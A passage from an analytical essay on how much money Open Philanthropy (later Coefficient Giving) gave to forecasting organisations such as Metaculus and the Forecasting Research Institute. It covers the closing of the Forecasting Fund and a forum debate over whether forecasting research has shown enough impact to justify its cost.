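The two organisations continued to receive most of the money. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records a further $2.75 million grant, which the foundation expected to improve forecasts on AI and biosecurity and so help people in those fields make better decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a three-year grant of $10.08 million, awarded in February 2025.

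### What the grants paid for

The foundation also paid for some projects separately. It gave the institute $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk, evidently for the adversarial collaboration. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.07 million over two years to set up a panel of AI experts, presumably LEAP. At LEAP's standard rates, participants' fees would come to about $1.4 million over two years (own calculation), so the panel must also have other funding. Open Philanthropy also gave $550,000 to Sage, which makes forecasting tools, and $610,000 to Mantic, which develops AI forecasters.

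The table groups the main grants and contracts by purpose (own totals). It leaves out several smaller ones.

| Purpose | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's platform | $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million | $11.25 million |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's general work | $6.31 million and $10.08 million | $16.39 million |
| Forecasts on stated AI topics | Expert panel, $1.07 million; Hypermind, $268,000; Good Judgment, $231,000; adversarial collaboration, $150,000; Metaculus AI contest, $100,000 | $1.82 million |
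| Software and AI forecasters | Mantic, $610,000; Sage, $550,000 | $1.16 million |

The Metaculus AI contest cost about $900 per question only because someone else paid for most of the platform. Open Philanthropy lists two payments to Metaculus for tournaments, totalling $632,400, and its platform grants come to about 18 times as much. If platform costs were added to the AI contest in that proportion, each question would cost about $17,000 (own calculation), not far below the $20,000 to $25,000 that Good Judgment charged.

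This calculation deliberately assigns too much of the cost to the AI contest, because Metaculus hosts many other questions and the contest began before the first platform grant. The $900 figure is the opposite extreme. It is appropriate for a new funder who wants to add one contest to a site that will exist anyway, but not for a foundation that keeps the site running.

The institute is a similar case. During the three years of its first large grant, it published the results of the 2022 tournament, the adversarial collaboration, the conditional trees, the biology panel, ForecastBench and the first waves of LEAP. Dividing $6.3 million by those six projects gives about $1.05 million each (own calculation), seven times the $150,000 grant for the adversarial collaboration. Leaving out the institute's smaller studies makes this figure too high, and leaving out its other income makes it too low.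 It is still probably closer than $150,000 to what a foundation would pay per project if it had to build such an organisation from nothing.

### The fund closes

The programme's last open call invited proposals for AI systems that forecast or help people reason. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8–10 million and, in its *Request for Proposals*, asked for forecasts that would guide action. Its example of a forecast that wouldn't was a candidate's chance of winning an election moving from 45% to 60%. Most people would do nothing differently after hearing the new number, even if the election matters a great deal.

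Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The foundation gave no reason in either announcement.

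### The case for stopping

Soon afterwards, Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on a forum for effective altruists. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

Abramovitch thinks forecasting enthusiasts started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve, as blockchain enthusiasts did. He estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He accepts that this might have been a reasonable risk at first, but argues that funders who back unlikely projects have to stop when those projects don't succeed. Work on other causes has got hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria, whereas he knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led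 to a demonstrably better decision.

He also argues that if forecasts were so valuable, funders would mostly have paid forecasting teams or subsidised markets on important questions, but they paid for platforms and tools instead. He suspects that forecasting keeps getting charitable funding because it is a game that effective altruists enjoy. Moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge, even though usually nothing depends on it.

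The $100 million figure is hard to confirm. It is more than twice Open Philanthropy's own total, though it also covers other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold. The estimate contained at least one error, which Abramovitch promised to correct after the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy he had listed as receiving millions, replied that most of its income came from clients. Another commenter put spending from AI and other long-term budgets at perhaps $10 million a year, even counting projects that many people wouldn't call forecasting. A third gave the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 as $15.9 million. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year, so the fund accounted for less than 1.6% of it (own calculation).

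Whether the money mainly went to platforms depends on how one classifies the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus's platform and the software grants make up 41% of the $30.6 million in the table. If the institute's general grants also count as infrastructure, the share is 94% (own calculations). The lower figure seems fairer, because those general grants paid for a good deal of forecasting. Abramovitch is plainly right about Metaculus, though.

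His inference from spending is weaker, because low spending can mean either that forecasts are useless or that the people who would use them have no budget for them. One commenter gave the example of officials whose mandate doesn't allow them to buy forecasts. Research on forecasting methods also benefits many organisations, so no single one has much reason to pay for it alone.

### The institute's reply

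Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied at length under the essay. He said the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have before its models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American government agencies, but that he couldn't publish most of the details.

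The effects he could describe were less direct. The International AI Safety Report, RAND studies and several newspapers had cited the institute's work. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have influenced many people's careers. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many users. He admitted that most attempts to measure such benefits had disappointed him. Since governments and foundations spend billions on AI policy, he thought it reasonable to spend a very small part of that on finding out whose expectations deserve trust.

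His main example was the economic effects of AI. Economists have a lot of influence over how governments will respond, and some AI researchers think the economists are badly wrong about the next few years. If someone records both groups' forecasts now, officials can later see which group to listen to. This is a good argument for cheap, regular surveys, but it does little to justify large platform grants.

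Rosenberg's own criticisms overlap with Abramovitch's. Forecasting research had fallen far short of his earlier hopes, and he was unsure whether it would have enough impact in future. Experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and the institute still needed to identify people whose AI forecasts deserve trust. He thought panels worked best alongside detailed research by specialists who disagree, but such research often doesn't exist. His studies had also attracted few experts who expect AI to transform the world soon, so they couldn't properly test that view against expectations of more gradual change. He was optimistic partly because he expected AI to make forecasts far cheaper.

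### What the critics said back

One commenter pointed out that Rosenberg's defence relied mostly on the AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete for money with other AI safety work. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Since March 2026 the foundation has moved closer to this by making forecasting grants from funds with other purposes.

Other critics questioned whether influence on AI companies does any good. One person in the same discussion leaned towards the view that most work with the companies speeds up dangerous development, but found the opposite view almost as convincing. Another critic doubted that companies follow their scaling policies when profits are at stake, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could weaken those policies. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which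 superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answers the worry about low estimates better than the doubt about whether companies follow their policies. Even if a company confirmed that a forecast had changed its policy, that wouldn't show that the new policy was better or that the company kept to it.

Another objection was that asking three smart people is more informative than consulting a crowd. A researcher who studies forecasts of social science experiments replied that small groups do work well, and that people know this because of forecasting research. In her data, averaging forecasts reduced the squared error by about 60%, and much of that benefit came from the first five forecasts. Small statistical adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error, for a total reduction of about 84% (own calculation). These forecasts were about experiments, so the gain on AI questions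 could be quite different.

A grantmaker at Founders Pledge took a position between the two sides. He agreed that effective altruists were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified. He knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, so he saw little point in paying for more precision. But he had recently investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone he consulted saw the forecasts as a by-product. They valued having to write clear questions, bring disagreements into the open and break an argument into parts. If that is the real benefit, a foundation should pay for forecasting inside the organisations that make decisions, which would provide it more directly than a public website.

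The Swift Centre's representative made a similar complaint from experience. He thought forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it for platforms and research, while hardly anyone had funded work with decision-makers. He said his organisation was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, but he gave no details that would let a reader judge the result.

### Which effects can an outsider check?

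| Claimed effect | What outsiders can confirm | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament helped inspire a $25 million programme of grants for AI benchmarks | The programme's public description cites the tournament | Whether the foundation would have launched it anyway |
| Reports and newspapers use the institute's forecasts | The citations | Whether any reader acted on them |
| Forecasts of AI timelines changed people's careers | Career advice that relies on such forecasts | How many people moved, and whether they do more good now |
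| Research on cultured meat moved money towards better animal welfare campaigns | That the research exists | How much money moved, and whether the forecasts were right |
| AI companies and governments changed their decisions after private advice | Almost nothing | What changed, and whether it helped |

The best-documented case is the benchmark programme, which Open Philanthropy opened in late 2023, a few months after the tournament's results came out, to pay for tests of whether AI agents can do difficult real-world work. The foundation argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the debate over AI's near-term effects. As evidence, it cited the tournament's finding that people who disagreed sharply about catastrophe made similar forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH. It also cited early results from the adversarial collaboration as a sign that harder, more realistic tests might change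 people's minds.

According to Rosenberg, the foundation told the institute that the tournament had played a role in the programme's launch. That fits the published text, but there were also other influences. The programme's staff had talked to many AI researchers, and critics had already published many complaints that the benchmarks were too narrow. Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, commented on a draft, so some of the influence may have come from his advice rather than the forecasts.

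The tournament's poor accuracy on benchmarks did no harm here. Its participants underestimated the pace of progress, so the existing tests became too easy even sooner than they expected, which strengthened the case for harder ones. If they had overestimated it, the foundation could have replaced tests that would have stayed useful for years.

The programme excluded forecasting tournaments from its grants and named the 2022 one as an example. Open Philanthropy did use the programme's budget to test AI forecasters. It paid the $532,400 for Metaculus's contests between humans and language models, and $100,000 for the institute to develop a forecasting benchmark with Steinhardt's laboratory. Together these made up about 2.5% of the $25 million (own calculation).

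The private advice could matter more than anything in the public record. Rosenberg says the institute has shown confidential case studies to its funders, so a large donor can ask to see them and, ideally, speak to the officials involved. As one critic pointed out, a small donor has to rely on the word of people whose salaries depend on the advice being seen as valuable.

### What would repay a $500,000 study?

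Suppose a study costs C and informs a grant budget of B. It leads the foundation to move a share s of the budget to better projects, and each dollar moved does g more good than it would have done, measured against what an average grant dollar achieves. The study pays for itself when

s × B × g = C, so s = C / (B × g).

If g is 100%, the new projects do an extra dollar's worth of good for every dollar moved. The table gives the share of each budget that a $500,000 study would have to move (own calculations). The first budget is the upper end of the foundation's planned spending on AI for forecasting and reasoning, the second is that of the benchmark programme, and the third is roughly all the foundation's giving in 2025.

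| Budget | Gain of 100% | Gain of 50% | Gain of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| $25 million | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Few forecasts bear on a foundation's whole budget, so the bottom row, where almost any study looks worthwhile, rarely applies. An estimate of AI extinction risk doesn't help staff choose which malaria charity to support. A study may also leave the plan unchanged. If the chance of changing it is only one in ten, a worthwhile study has to move ten times as large a share of the budget when it does. For the $25 million budget and a 50% gain, that share is 40%.

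The 2022 tournament, which had a budget of $572,000, could plausibly pass this test on the benchmark programme alone. Suppose it raised the chance that the foundation would launch the programme by ten percentage points. It would then have paid for itself if the benchmark grants did at least 23% more good than the $25 million would have done elsewhere (own calculation). Nobody has measured that gain, but it isn't absurd to hope for one that large.

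The result is less favourable once organisation costs are included. If forecasting produced a 50% gain and the programme got all the credit, the extra value would be $12.5 million. That would cover the institute's first large grant twice over, but not the roughly $17.8 million Open Philanthropy has awarded it in total. To cover its $44 million cost, the foundation's whole forecasting programme would need to have improved the use of $88 million in grants by the same 50% (own calculations). The public record shows at most $25 million in such grants, so the case for the whole programme depends on effects that only the institute, its clients and its funders can see, or on benefits that haven't arrived yet.
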